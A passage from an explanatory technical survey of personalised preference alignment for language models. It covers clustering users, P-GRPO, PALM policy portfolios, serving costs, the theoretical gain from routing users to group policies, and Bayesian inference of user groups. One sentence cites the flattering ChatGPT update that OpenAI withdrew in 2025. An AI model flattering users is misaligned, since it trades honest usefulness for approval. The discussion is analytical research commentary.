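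Here n is the number of comparisons per user, so recruiting more users doesn't reduce the leading term. This is because the bound has to hold for every possible assignment of users to clusters, including ones that fit the noise. The bound falls with the fourth root of n, so if the mismatch were zero, halving it would take roughly 16 times as many comparisons per user. The corresponding bound for individual reward models built on shared features falls with the square root, so four times as many would be enough. The theory therefore doesn't show that clusters outperform fully individual models. Park and colleagues use clusters because fine-tuning a language model for each person may be impractical.

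The bound also gives only a worst case, so a developer can't use it to find the best K. The practical approach is to try several values and see which best predicts held-out choices.

It is also possible to avoid choosing K. Liu, Ghaffari and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Clustering of Preference Learning with Active-data Augmentation*, start from one target user and add data from everyone whose estimated preferences are similar enough. The developer sets a threshold γ for how similar that is. Their bound on the loss is proportional to

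√d × (1 + γ√N₁) / √λ,

where d is the number of dimensions of preference, N₁ is the number of borrowed comparisons from people who in fact differ from the target, and λ measures how much the pooled data reveals about the dimension it covers worst. A looser threshold raises λ, which helps, but also raises N₁. In simulations on synthetic data and Reddit summaries, the method's loss was 61% lower than that of k-means clustering, with the largest advantage when data was scarce.

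The most direct evidence on coarse and fine clusters comes from a method that trains one model conditioned on the user. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (Wang, Peters and colleagues, 2026) modifies GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. GRPO samples a batch of responses to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the batch's average, dividing each score's distance from the average by the batch's standard deviation. The modified version, P-GRPO, instead uses the average and standard deviation of all past rewards in the user's cluster. A response with a reward of 0.5 is therefore reinforced in a cluster that averages 0.3 but discouraged in one that averages 0.8.

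One test of P-GRPO used MovieLens, a dataset of film ratings from about 6,000 people, and asked the model to predict which film a person watched next. K-means sorted the people into ten clusters by age, gender and occupation. Choosing among four films, an 8-billion-parameter model was right 65.8% of the time after P-GRPO and 63.8% after ordinary GRPO. In a separate comparison with other personalisation methods, the figures were 75.7% and 71.9%.

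Wang and colleagues then varied the number of clusters. Ten clusters reached a higher training reward than one. The single-cluster run also used a running average of past rewards, so the difference came from the clustering. In a finer sweep, accuracy improved with more clusters, and the gap between the best- and worst-served clusters was smallest at about 20. With very large numbers of clusters, performance fell because each cluster had too few samples.

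Having more clusters helps only if they group similar people. Ten clusters with random membership gave no gain. As the researchers replaced 25%, 50%, 75% and then 100% of the cluster labels with random ones, the advantage over ordinary GRPO gradually shrank to nothing.

These results fit the trade-off between bias and variance, but the explanation for P-GRPO's advantage is less certain. Wang and colleagues argue that ordinary GRPO favours majority tastes because it mixes rewards from different groups. But as they define it, each batch contains responses to one prompt for one user, so its average doesn't mix groups. Subtracting a different average shifts the rewards for all responses to a prompt equally, which to a first approximation leaves the expected update unchanged. Much of the effect may come from how much weight each prompt gets. The best number of clusters for film choices by demographic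 group is also a poor guide to how many groups want different kinds of feedback on a draft.

### What happens to small groups

Clustering can overlook a small group even if its members disagree strongly with everyone else. Suppose 95% of users prefer gentle feedback to blunt by a gap of 1, while 5% prefer blunt by a gap of 3. Half of the majority also prefers long answers and half prefers short ones, each by a gap of 1, while the small group doesn't care about length. Users compare responses on tone and on length equally often. With K = 2 and plenty of comparisons per user, splitting the population by length improves the fit about twice as much as separating out the small group. The users who prefer blunt feedback would then be split between two clusters where most users prefer gentle feedback, and routing would serve them no better than a blended policy.

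A third cluster would solve this, but the small group's policy would be trained on less data. If 1,000 users each compare A with B five times, the majority in the 80/20 population supplies 4,000 comparisons and group 2 supplies 1,000. Even if the developer knows everyone's group, the standard error of the estimated gap is 0.07 for group 2, twice the majority's. For a group of 1% it would be 0.32, when the true gap is 1. Realistic reward models have many more quantities to estimate, so imprecise estimates are a problem for larger groups too.

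Average accuracy can hide poor service to such groups. In the P-GRPO experiments, Wang and colleagues also tested variational preference learning, which infers each user's tastes as hidden variables. It raised accuracy to 75.3%, almost as high as P-GRPO's, but the gap between the best- and worst-served clusters was 23.2 percentage points, compared with 12.5 under ordinary GRPO and 11.3 under P-GRPO. Another variant computed each cluster's average only within the current batch. Its gap was similar to P-GRPO's, but its accuracy was lower, at 73.7%, which the researchers attributed to the small number of examples from rare clusters in each batch.

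Choosing which comparisons to collect can also help. Liu and colleagues extend their method to ask the target user about the dimensions of preference that existing data covers worst. They prove that if a few dimensions are the bottleneck, one well-chosen question can be worth up to d ordinary comparisons. In their simulations, this reduced the loss by 58% compared with adding random questions. For a small group, asking better questions may be more realistic than finding thousands of new members.

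### A few policies for every weighting

The methods so far discover groups from choices. A developer who already has reward models for particular qualities, such as helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, can instead ask how few policies would serve every balance between them. *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2026) describes a user by weights w_1, …, w_d that add up to 1. A policy's value to that user is the weighted sum of its average rewards, minus a penalty for departing from the reference policy. The paper's algorithm, PALM, builds a *portfolio*, a set of policies that includes a nearly optimal one for every weighting.

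A finite set of policies can be enough because a policy that is best for one weighting is nearly best for similar ones. In the feedback example, suppose each group's values are treated as a reward and each reward is given a weight. As with population shares, the best policy gives C unless one group's weight exceeds 0.7, in which case it gives that group's favourite. A set of three policies therefore includes the best one for every weighting.

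PALM has to find such a set without knowing where the boundaries lie. It first lays a grid over the weightings, spacing weights by a constant ratio down to a small cutoff, below which it stops refining. Evenly spaced points would be too coarse near zero, where moving from 0.05 to 0.1 doubles a quality's importance.

Training a policy for every grid point would take a lot of compute, so PALM trains new policies only as needed. For each point, it compares the best value that existing policies achieve with an upper limit on what any policy could achieve. One such limit is the straight line joining the optimal values at two weightings that PALM has already solved. The optimal value is a convex function of the weights, so it can't rise above that line between the two weightings.

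In the example, PALM might first train policies for w = 0 and w = 1, which each achieve a value of 1. At w = 0.5, the line gives an upper limit of 1, but the existing policies achieve only 0.5, so PALM trains a third policy, which always gives C and achieves 0.7. The largest remaining gaps are at w = 0.3 and w = 0.7, where the line gives 0.82 and the portfolio achieves 0.7. If the developer tolerates a 15% shortfall, the search can stop after three policies. Finally, PALM removes any policies that the others make unnecessary.

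Kim and colleagues prove that the portfolio has at most

d × (2 + (6/μ) log(1/α))^(d−1)

policies, where μ sets the tolerated proportional error and α the cutoff near zero. The proportional error can be as large as 2μ, with a further fixed error that depends on α, μ, and the sizes of the rewards and the penalty. The guarantee is very loose. With μ = 0.1 and α = 0.01, it allows up to 557 policies for two rewards and about 86 million for four. The portfolios in the experiments were much smaller:

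| Task | Rewards | Grid points | Policies optimised | Policies kept | Optimisations avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLVR-GSM (brevity, helpfulness) | 2 | 13 | 6–13 | 3 | 20% |
| Safety Alignment | 2 | 25 | 8 | 4 | 68% |
| Helpful Assistants | 3 | 61 | 14 | 6 | 77% |
| HelpSteer | 4 | 14,911 | 11–12 | 5 | 99.92% |

The 99.92% reduction in optimisations is relative to optimising a policy for every grid point, which a developer would be unlikely to do. Picking five evenly spaced weightings would take only five optimisations, fewer than PALM used. PALM's advantage is in coverage. At equal portfolio sizes, its worst shortfall was generally smaller than that of evenly spaced or random weightings. It also generally did better than a version that used an evenly spaced grid and a similar number of optimisations.

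Spacing the reward weights evenly can waste a policy, because two of the policies may give nearly the same answer. In the safety task, for example, when asked whether it is wrong to kill rabbits for fun, the policy with weights of 0.5 and 0.5 gave almost the same answer as the policy with all its weight on the second reward. PALM chose weights of about 0.7 and 0.3, and the resulting answer differed from those of the policies at both extremes.

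Kim and colleagues built the portfolio using four of HelpSteer's 19 rewards, which overlapped little with one another. When they tested it on weightings of all 19, it did only moderately worse. Many qualities with different names were correlated, so a few policies could cover most of the variation.

PALM covers every weighting of the rewards the developer supplied, so a small group can't be left out as it can with clustering. But this holds only if the group's preferences are a weighted sum of those rewards. If none of the rewards measures bluntness, no weighting will produce a policy for people who want blunt feedback. Clustering can pick up a preference that nobody thought to measure, provided that the comparisons reveal it. A fixed weighting also can't represent someone who wants humour in a birthday message and none in a medical answer. Finally, PALM doesn't prioritise common weightings,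 so it may keep a policy that suits none of the system's users.

### Storing and serving the policies

A developer can implement group policies as separate models, as adapters on one model, or as a single model that receives the group as an input. An *adapter* is a small set of extra parameters, and training changes only these. The most common kind, LoRA, adds the product of two thin matrices to a large one. Kim and colleagues used it for HelpSteer. If the large matrix is 4,096 by 4,096 and the thin ones are 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096, LoRA adds 131,072 parameters to the original 16.8 million, an increase of 0.8%.

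For a model with 8 billion parameters at two bytes each, the approximate costs of serving five groups are:

| Design | Storage | Work when answering | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate models | 80 GB | Each model needs its own memory and its own queue of requests | A small group's model takes up hardware while idle |
| One model with adapters | 16.6 GB | Requests share the main model, with a little extra work for each adapter | Small adapters limit how far policies can differ |
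| One conditioned model | 16 GB | Same as for an ordinary model | Training for one group can change answers for another |

Separate models make sense if the groups are few and large, or need very different behaviour. For differences in tone, adapters seem a better default. They keep the groups' training separate with little overhead, and the developer can add or remove a group without retraining the others. A conditioned model is the cheapest to serve and lets small groups benefit from large groups' data, but the developer has to check that the model responds to the group label and doesn't drift towards the majority's style.

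Switching policies in the middle of a conversation also takes extra computation. Language models save intermediate calculations for the text so far, and those calculations depend on the model's parameters. If the router switches to a different model or adapter after a long exchange, the new one generally has to process the conversation again.

A developer with five group policies has to check five sets of behaviour for errors and unsafe answers, even if adapters or conditioning let the policies share nearly all their parameters. Kim and colleagues point out that human review and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful answers, can be expensive. The developer also has to repeat the group training and the tests whenever the underlying model changes. Because adapters take so little storage, these recurring costs are likely to limit the number of groups well before storage does.

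## What perfect routing would gain, and for whom

Before building a router, a developer can calculate how much a perfect one would gain. Under the usual model of preference training, no real router could gain more. The calculation also shows which users would benefit, but it relies on assumptions that fail in some ordinary cases.

### What a group loses under another policy

Let V_k(q) be the value of policy q to group k, counted as average reward minus the KL penalty. The rearrangement used earlier for the blend also works for a single group, and gives V_k(q) = β log Z_k − β × KL(q ‖ π_k), where π_k is the group's own best policy. The second term is zero when q is π_k, so any other policy costs the group

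V_k(π_k) − V_k(q) = β × KL(q ‖ π_k).

Tang, Cohen and colleagues (2025) prove this identity in *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm*. KL divergence is never negative, so no group can do better than with its own policy. The loss is largest when q often gives responses that π_k almost never gives.

In the feedback example, suppose the only possible replies are the blunt A and the gentle B, and the reference policy gives each half the time. With β = 0.5, group 1's own policy gives A 88% of the time. A blend that gives A and B equally often has a KL divergence of 0.434 from that policy, so group 1 loses 0.217 under the blend.

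This figure includes the training penalty. Group 1's average reward falls by 0.38, from 0.88 to 0.50, but its own policy incurs a penalty of 0.16 for diverging from the reference. Whether users would notice that 0.16 depends on how well the penalty reflects faults that the reward model misses.

### The gain over the best blend

If everyone gets the same policy q, the average loss compared with perfect routing is β × Σ w_k KL(q ‖ π_k), where w_k is group k's share of users. The best blend makes this as small as possible. To find the minimum, take the geometric mean of the group policies, weighted by group share, and add it up over all responses:

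S = Σ_y π_1(y)^(w_1) × π_2(y)^(w_2) × …

Expanding the logarithms then gives

Σ_k w_k KL(q ‖ π_k) = KL(q ‖ π*) − log S,

where π* is the geometric mean rescaled to add up to 1, which is also the policy that training on average reward produces. The first term on the right is zero when q equals π*, so

gain from perfect routing = −β log S.

This result rests on a classical identity. Vecer (2026) restates it in *Geometric and Arithmetic Likelihood Aggregation for Diffusions with Heterogeneous Volatility* while studying how to combine conflicting models of random processes, and *Information from coincidences* (2026) derives the same minimum. S measures how much the group policies overlap. If they are identical, S is 1 and routing gains nothing. S falls towards 0 as the policies have fewer responses in common.

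Vecer also shows that reversing the order of the policies in the KL divergence, and so averaging KL(π_k ‖ q), would make the arithmetic mean the best choice. Random assignment produces this mean. By this measure, it is the single policy that most closely imitates what the group policies write, but it gives users less value.

In the 50/50 population with β = 0.5 and only A and B available, each response contributes √(0.881 × 0.119) = 0.324 to S, so S is 0.648 and the gain is −0.5 × log 0.648 = 0.217. If the mixed response C is also available, group 1's policy gives A 59% of the time, B 8% and C 33%. A and B then contribute 0.218 each, and C contributes 0.326 because both groups' policies give it equally often. S rises to 0.763 and the gain falls to 0.135.

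A good compromise therefore removes more than a third of the case for routing. The strength of the penalty matters too:

| β | Gain without C | Gain with C |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.08 |

A heavier penalty keeps every policy close to the reference, so there is less difference between the policies for a router to exploit.

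These figures are for a single prompt on which the groups disagree. If the groups disagree on one prompt in ten and want the same thing on the rest, the average gain per prompt is a tenth as large.

A developer with a reward model for each group can estimate the gain before training any policies. The gain equals Σ w_k β log Z_k − β log Z, where Z_k is the average of e^(r_k/β) over the reference policy's responses and Z is the same average for the blended reward. The developer can estimate these averages by sampling responses from the reference policy and scoring them with each group's reward model. When β is small, a few high-scoring responses dominate the averages, so the estimate needs many samples. Adding a constant to one group's scores doesn't change the result, but multiplying them by a constant does, so the estimate still assumes that the groups' scores share the same scale.

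### Who gets the gain

The average gain conceals a large difference between groups of unequal size. With A, B and C all available and a blend that maximises average reward, perfect routing has these effects:

| Population | Penalty | Group 1's gain | Group 2's gain | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | β = 0.5 | 0.135 | 0.135 | 0.135 |
| 80/20 | β = 0.5 | 0.019 | 0.349 | 0.085 |
| 50/50 | None | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
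| 80/20 | None | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |

As group 1 grows, the blend moves towards the response group 1 prefers. Group 1 then has less to gain from routing and group 2 has more, but group 2 has fewer people, so the average gain falls. A developer who looks only at the average will therefore see the weakest case for routing in the population where the minority would gain the most from it.

In the 80/20 population with β = 0.5, group 2 receives 82% of the total gain. The developer could achieve that share of the gain by training a separate policy for group 2 and leaving group 1 on the blended policy.

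### Why the objectives agree under perfect routing

The average-reward, max-min and Nash objectives recommend different blends for the 80/20 population because improving one group's policy makes the other's worse. Perfect routing removes this conflict. Group 1 gets A, group 2 gets B, and both receive 1, the most they could have. Without a KL penalty, the comparison is:

| Objective | Its best blend | Blend's score | Routing's score | Group 1's gain | Group 2's gain |
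|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average value | Always A | 0.80 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Max-min | Always C | 0.70 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Nash | One third A, two thirds C | 0.72 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.53 |

The three objectives still give different values for routing, because each compares it with a different blend. But a developer who can route perfectly doesn't have to choose among the objectives. The same is true of any objective that never scores an outcome lower because one group is better off, provided each group can have its own policy.

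Max-min doesn't always require this outcome. If the best possible policy for group 2 were worth only 0.6, any policy that gave group 1 at least 0.6 would satisfy max-min. An objective that penalised the gap between the groups could even favour making group 1 worse off. It therefore matters whether a fairness measure tracks the worst-off group's value or only the gap between the groups.

### Where the assumptions fail

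The calculation counts only how much the response is worth to the user. Suppose a manager in group 1 pastes in a draft by an employee in group 2, then forwards the assistant's feedback to the employee. The router correctly gives the manager A, which is worth 1 to the manager but 0 to the employee, for a total of 1. C would have been worth 0.7 to each of them, for a total of 1.4.

In the position paper *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) proposes a boundary for such cases. Factual accuracy, safety-critical information and anything that could harm third parties should be the same for everyone, while behaviour that mainly affects the user, such as tone, format and level of detail, can vary. This is a sensible default, but the manager's case shows that tone can affect other people too. Responses may also change what users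 believe and pass on, and that effect is harder to quantify.

Groups may also contain people with opposite tastes. Suppose a developer routes by age in a population that is half younger and half older. Among younger users, 60% share group 1's values and 40% share group 2's, while among older users the proportions are reversed. For younger users, A averages 0.6, B 0.4 and C 0.7. C is the best single response for both age groups and also the best blend, so perfect routing by age gains nothing, while routing by taste would gain 0.3.

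If 80% of each age group share its main taste, giving younger users A and older users B raises average value from 0.7 to 0.8. But one user in five drops from 0.7 to 0, even though the router has placed everyone in the right age group.

The calculation also assumes that the developer has each group's ideal policy. In practice, training produces an approximation, and a group gains from routing only if that approximation is closer to the ideal, in KL divergence, than the blend is. In the 80/20 population with β = 0.5, group 1 loses only 0.019 under the blend, so a small training error could outweigh its gain from routing. In the earlier clustering example, hard assignment inflated a reward gap of 1 to 1.4. If all of group 1's rewards were inflated by 40%, the group would lose 0.009, about half of what it stood to gain. Inflating them by 60% would remove nearly all of the gain. Group 2 can tolerate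 much larger training errors, but it supplies a quarter as much data.

Finally, people may not choose what is good for them. Suppose the draft is a job application, and members of group 2 prefer B as usual, but their applications fail when they use it. Measured by outcomes, B might be worth 0.2 to them and C 0.8. Switching them from C to B would then appear to gain 0.3 by their stated preferences but leave them 0.6 worse off.

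A blended policy has the same problem if it learns from the same choices. The flattering ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025, for example, was a single default for everyone. But routing can concentrate the harm on the people most drawn to a bad response, when a compromise would have given them something better. Gârbacea acknowledges that stated preferences often conflict with behaviour and shift with mood and framing, and argues for modelling stable tastes, such as communication style, separately from changeable ones, such as tolerance for risk. That would help with inconsistent preferences, but it wouldn't help someone who consistently prefers reassurance to useful criticism.

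### Too few policies for the groups

Perfect routing removes the conflict between groups only if each group can have its own policy. Suppose three groups make up 50%, 30% and 20% of users, and each values its own policy at 1 and the others' policies at 0. The developer can afford two policies and has two plans:

| Plan | 50% group | 30% group | 20% group | Average | Worst-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
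| Serve the two largest groups | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Serve the largest, share a policy between the others | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

Average value favours serving the two largest groups. Max-min and Nash favour the shared policy, because the other plan leaves the smallest group with nothing. The objectives also conflicted over blends, but here the conflict is over who has to share. If the shared policy were worth more than 0.6 to both smaller groups, all three objectives would favour sharing.

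The best plan doesn't always give the largest group its own policy. If the 50% and 20% groups had a compromise worth 0.9 to both, they could share it while the 30% group had a policy to itself. The average would then be 0.93 and the minimum 0.9, which beats both plans in the table.

Voting theorists know this problem as committee selection. Under a rule that John Chamberlin and Paul Courant proposed in 1983, each voter is represented by one committee member, and the best committee maximizes the total score that voters give their own representatives. Here the policies are the committee members and the users are the voters. Perfect routing gives each user the available policy that suits them best, but the developer still has to choose which policies to offer.

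Choosing policies also resembles the *k-median* problem, in which a planner places k facilities to minimise people's total distance to the nearest one. Here the distance is the loss, β × KL(q ‖ π_k). KL divergence isn't a true distance, since swapping its two arguments changes the result, so guarantees for k-median methods that rely on true distances don't automatically apply. A planner who cared about the worst-off user would minimise the largest loss instead of the total.

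Ivanov and Ben-Porat (2024), in *Personalized Reinforcement Learning with a Budget of Policies*, study this problem where regulators have to approve each policy, as they might for medical devices or self-driving cars. Checking every assignment of users to policies is impractical, because even 25 users and three policies allow 3^25 assignments, or about 850 billion. Their algorithm instead alternates between assigning users to policies and training the policies, as in k-means. Both steps aim to increase total reward. They prove that the algorithm reaches a local maximum of total welfare if training finds the best policy at each step.

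One of their tests used a grid of 25 squares. Each of 25 simulated users wanted a character to visit a particular square, and the reward was higher the sooner the character returned to the start. With a policy for every user, the best possible average reward was 93.6. Ten policies achieved more than 90, and three more than 85. A few policies did nearly as well because one short trip could serve users whose squares were close together. Users of a language model might have less compatible wishes.

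The test also exposed a weakness in a common way of finding groups. The comparison method trained one policy for everybody, then clustered users by their rewards under it. That policy visited every square, so all users received the same reward and clustering could not separate them. The feedback example has the same problem. If every user gets C, both groups value it at 0.7, so a developer can't tell from their ratings that one group would prefer A and the other B. The developer may have to show users something other than the compromise to discover that they disagree.

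Ivanov and Ben-Porat acknowledge that maximising total reward can treat some users unfairly, and suggest max-min or Nash objectives where that matters. A developer unsure which objective to use could train several candidates. *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (2025) notes that most work on reinforcement learning for several stakeholders fixes one welfare objective and optimises one policy. It develops small portfolios of policies that approximately optimise a class of objectives. Somebody still has to decide which policies to deploy.

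### Direct comparisons

Two studies from 2026 compare separate models with a shared one, though neither trained separate language model policies. In *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested the PREC method on four simulated robots. They created 30 artificial users who weighted three qualities differently. For two of the robots, these were energy efficiency, stable posture and a regular gait. Each user labelled 50 or 100 short movement clips as good or bad.

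PREC first uses unlabelled data to learn a representation of movements. It then alternates between assigning users to reward models and retraining the models, as ClusterDPO does with policies. A user's labels have full weight in their own cluster and 5% weight in each of the others, which makes a cluster with few members less likely to overfit. Finally, PREC trains one policy per cluster.

The researchers compared grouping users into two, three or five clusters against a single pooled policy, separate policies for all 30 users, and three other methods. They scored each policy by the users' true preferences on three measures: average value, average value for the worst-off 30% of users, and the geometric mean of users' values (the Nash objective). Three and five clusters gave the highest values on all four robots and all three measures when the labels were accurate. Most of this advantage remained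 when noise altered 16% or 28% of the labels.

A further test on one robot varied the number of labels per user. With 10 to 50 labels, PREC generally did much better than separate policies for each user. With 500, the separate policies had the highest average and Nash values. These results illustrate the premise about equal training, because separate policies are better in principle but only with enough data to train them.

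For the worst-off users, the pooled policy was best or nearly best when there were few labels, but its performance fell sharply between 100 and 500 labels. Kim, Lee and colleagues attribute this to conflicting preferences in the pooled data. As the data grows, the pooled policy may fit the most common tastes more closely and so serve unusual users worse.

PREC also left large differences between users. On the Ant robot, its average value across two, three and five clusters was 0.47 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the worst-off 30% of users averaged 0.17. All the users had supplied labels before the system assigned them policies, so the experiment doesn't show how well PREC would serve new users.

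Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, worked with text but stopped at reward models. They simulated 60 raters in three groups, who preferred concise, detailed or technical answers, and collected 971 comparisons on 20 prompts. Their method, PA-RLHF, clusters the feedback into three preference modes and trains a reward model for each. The accuracy of these models in predicting raters' choices was:

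| Preference mode | One pooled model | Separate models |
|---|---|---|
| Mode 0 | 41.2% | 68.8% |
| Mode 1 | 56.2% | 63.5% |
| Mode 2 | 40.3% | 73.1% |
| Overall | 46.9% | 67.9% |
| Gap between best and worst | 15.9 points | 9.6 points |

Every mode improved, as the theory predicts when a shared model serves conflicting preferences. But the pooled model was a weak baseline, since guessing would have been right 50% of the time. The paper also calls mode 1 the majority and the other two minorities, but each simulated group had 20 raters, so the results can't show that a larger group crowds out smaller ones.

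The test sample was also small. Gopinadh and colleagues held out a quarter of the raters, which gave roughly 240 comparisons, or about 80 per group. With so few, a 9.6-point gap between two groups could easily be chance. The improvement in overall accuracy is too large to dismiss as chance, but it shows only that separate models predicted these simulated choices better, since nobody received an answer from a policy trained on them.

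### The arguments for separate policies and for a shared one

There is little evidence so far, so much of the disagreement rests on argument. Gârbacea objects that training on aggregated preferences serves an "average user" who may not exist. She calls personalisation a Pareto improvement, meaning some users gain and nobody loses. In support, she cites gains of 15–30% over non-personalised models on LaMP, a benchmark for personalised language models.

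The loss formula supports the Pareto claim under its assumptions, since no group can do worse with its own policy than with a blend. But breaking any of those assumptions can leave someone worse off, such as the employee who receives the manager's blunt feedback or the younger user who wanted gentleness. The LaMP results are a reason to expect benefits, but they don't show that every group gains.

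A policy can suit no one perfectly and still leave little for routing to gain, so the objection about the average user is weaker than it sounds. In the feedback example, C is nobody's favourite, yet both groups value it at 0.7. Gârbacea says that if 60% of annotators prefer direct answers and 40% prefer caveats, a model trained on averaged preferences will optimise for directness. If a compromise as good as C were available, true averaging at 60/40 would choose it, although pooled training might still favour the majority's response.

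Her argument is stronger when people differ in several ways. Suppose 20% of users are in the minority on tone, 20% on length and 20% on technical depth, independently of one another. Only 0.8% are in the minority on all three, but a blend that always followed the majority would disappoint the 49% who are in the minority on at least one. Routing would need eight group policies to cover every combination, so some groups would be more likely to have to share a policy.

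The best case for one shared policy starts with how little many users would gain from routing. If the blended policy already suits the majority, routing mostly benefits a minority, and some of them can get what they want by asking for it in the prompt. With one policy, auditors can examine one set of behaviour, two people who ask the same question can expect the same treatment, and the developer doesn't need a profile of either of them. A shared policy also avoids the harm from wrong assignments and poorly trained group policies.

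Gârbacea responds that a satisfied user may not know how much better a personalised system could be, and that reports of general satisfaction can hide a badly served minority. This is a good reply to anyone who defends a blended policy by its average rating. She also points out that a system that learns people's preferences spares them from having to keep asking for the same style.

She argues for "bounded personalization", which keeps facts and safety the same for everyone and lets style vary. This answers part of the objection about common standards, but the boundary between style and substance can be hard to draw. A user who gets B, which only hints at changes, may miss a serious problem, so A and B differ partly in substance.

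A developer could require every policy to name the main fault plainly, which would rule out B. In the 50/50 population without a penalty, routing would still give group 1 A, but it would now give group 2 C, the best response permitted for that group. Routing would then gain 0.15 on average instead of 0.3, all of it for group 1. In the 80/20 population, where the best permitted blend always gives A, group 1 would gain nothing from routing and group 2 would gain 0.7.

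## How the router infers group membership

Perfect routing assumes the developer knows which group every user belongs to. A real router has to estimate each user's group from what they declare, who they are, what they have chosen or written before, and what they are asking now. These sources differ in how much effort they take, how well they predict preferences and how quickly they go out of date, but a router can combine them in the same way.

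### Updating on evidence

In the 80/20 population, a new user has a 20% chance of belonging to group 2, which prefers gentle feedback. Written as odds, that is 1 to 4. By Bayes' rule, each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by how much likelier it is to come from group 2 than from group 1:

new odds = old odds × P(evidence | group 2) / P(evidence | group 1).

Suppose the assistant shows the user two versions of its feedback and asks which is better. Members of group 2 pick the gentler version 80% of the time and members of group 1 pick it 20% of the time, so each gentler choice multiplies the odds that the user is in group 2 by four. If those odds start at 1 to 4 (a 20% probability), one gentler choice moves them to 1 to 1 (50%), a second to 4 to 1 (80%), and a third to 16 to 1 (94%). Each choice of the blunter version divides the odds by four, so one choice of each kind returns the probability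 to 20%.

How much a user's choice reveals about their group depends on which responses are offered. With the values in the running example, a user from group 2 is only 2.7 times as likely as one from group 1 to pick the gentle response B over the blunt response A, and three such choices raise the probability that the user is in group 2 to 83%. For picking the mixed response C over A, the ratio is 1.6. A developer who wants to find out a user's group should therefore offer the two extremes, A and B, even if many users will end up with the mixed response.

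The multiplication also assumes that the answers are independent once the group is known. If someone asks for a softer tone three times during one bad afternoon, those requests are much weaker evidence than three independent ones. A router that treats them as independent will become too confident about the user's group.

### The cold start

Without any evidence, the router's best guess for every new user is group 1. The guess is right 80% of the time, and everyone it gets wrong belongs to group 2. The table shows how this changes as users answer questions like the one above, if the router always picks the likelier group:

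| Answers per user | Group 2 users sent to group 1's policy | Group 1 users sent to group 2's policy | All users misrouted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 20% |
| 2 | 36% | 4% | 10% |
| 4 | 18% | 3% | 6% |
| 8 | 6% | 1% | 2% |

The overall error rate falls quickly, but after eight answers a member of group 2 is still more than five times as likely as a member of group 1 to get the wrong policy.

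The router takes longer to identify members of smaller groups. If group 2 made up 1% of users, it would take four gentle answers in a row to raise the probability of membership above 50%, and it would then be only 72%. Requiring more evidence is right, because most people who give one or two unusual answers belong to the majority. But the delay affects the users whom the default suits worst. Asking everyone a few questions at sign-up would shorten it, though this would bother the many people whom the router would have served correctly anyway.

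### What users declare

Users can choose a setting in a few seconds, and their choice is direct evidence of what they want, though it can be wrong. If 5% of people in each group pick the wrong preset, perhaps because they misread its label, then 17% of those on the gentle preset in the 80/20 population belong to group 1. The router should still follow an explicit choice, since the user asked for it and can undo it, but later evidence that the choice was wrong is a reason to offer a change.

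The group is harder to infer for people who never open the menu. Suppose 30% of group 2 look for a gentler setting because the default bothers them, while only 5% of group 1 change anything. Among those who do nothing, the probability that a user belongs to group 2 falls only from 20% to 16%, and these users still include 70% of group 2.

Settings also depend on people being able to describe their own tastes. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) point out in *LoRe* that preferences can be hard to put into words, and that users may struggle to say how much weight they want on each quality. A setting can also become outdated without anyone noticing, for example when someone picks blunt feedback for one project and forgets the setting is on.

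### Demographic fields

Age, country and similar fields change slowly, and the user doesn't have to provide them again if the account already holds them. They are probably weak evidence of taste. Suppose 60% of group 2 is over 40, compared with 40% of group 1. A user in group 2 is then 1.5 times as likely to be over 40 as a user in group 1, which is weaker evidence than a single comparison of A with B. In the 80/20 population, learning that a user is over 40 raises the probability of group 2 from 20% to 27%, and learning that the user is younger lowers it to 14%. A router that picks the more likely group would choose group 1 in both cases.

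Measurements are consistent with this, although none is conclusive about people's preferences for feedback. In the film-rating experiment by Wang and colleagues, demographic clusters raised accuracy by two points and random clusters didn't help, so demographics provided a little information about which film people would watch next.

*FSPO* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) gives a more indirect measurement. The researchers created 1,500 synthetic users, each starting from a short description with an age, a gender, a region and a brief note on interests, and asked GPT-4o which of two responses each user would prefer. Its answers had an average entropy of 0.64 nats, equivalent to about a 66/34 split; a coin flip has 0.69. After the researchers added details to the descriptions wherever a preference was unclear, the entropy fell to 0.13, or roughly 97/3. These figures measure a language model's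 uncertainty about invented people, so they are only suggestive about real ones. But the short descriptions included more than demographics and still left preferences this uncertain, so demographic fields alone are unlikely to do better.

Bose and colleagues also object that demographic categories can hide differences within a group, but they didn't test a router that uses demographics, so they can't show how much accuracy is lost as a result. A demographic field can help with particular questions, such as one about retirement, but those questions often already reveal what the field would add.

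### Turning a few comparisons into a user vector

The Bayesian calculation requires a list of the groups and how often each group makes a given choice. Learned methods estimate both from other people's comparisons and then need only a few comparisons from a new user.

Sriyash Poddar and colleagues proposed an influential early version in 2024, called variational preference learning (VPL). An *encoder* network takes a user's comparisons and outputs a probability distribution over a vector z, a list of numbers meant to summarise the user's tastes. The reward model takes z as an extra input, so the same response can get different scores for different users. Training favours accurate predictions and penalises the encoder for moving z's distribution away from a standard bell curve, which makes it less likely to memorise individual users.

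In *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kim and Kim (2026) found that VPL can stop distinguishing users. The reward model also receives the prompt and the response, which are enough to predict many choices, so it can learn to ignore z. The encoder then minimises its penalty by giving every user the same distribution. This failure, called *posterior collapse*, leaves a single reward model for everybody, even though the system still appears to be personalised.

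Researchers exposed encoder collapse by giving each user an invented opposite who made the reverse choice in every comparison. A collapsed encoder gave both the same vector, while a working one gave them average vectors of opposite sign with the same uncertainty.

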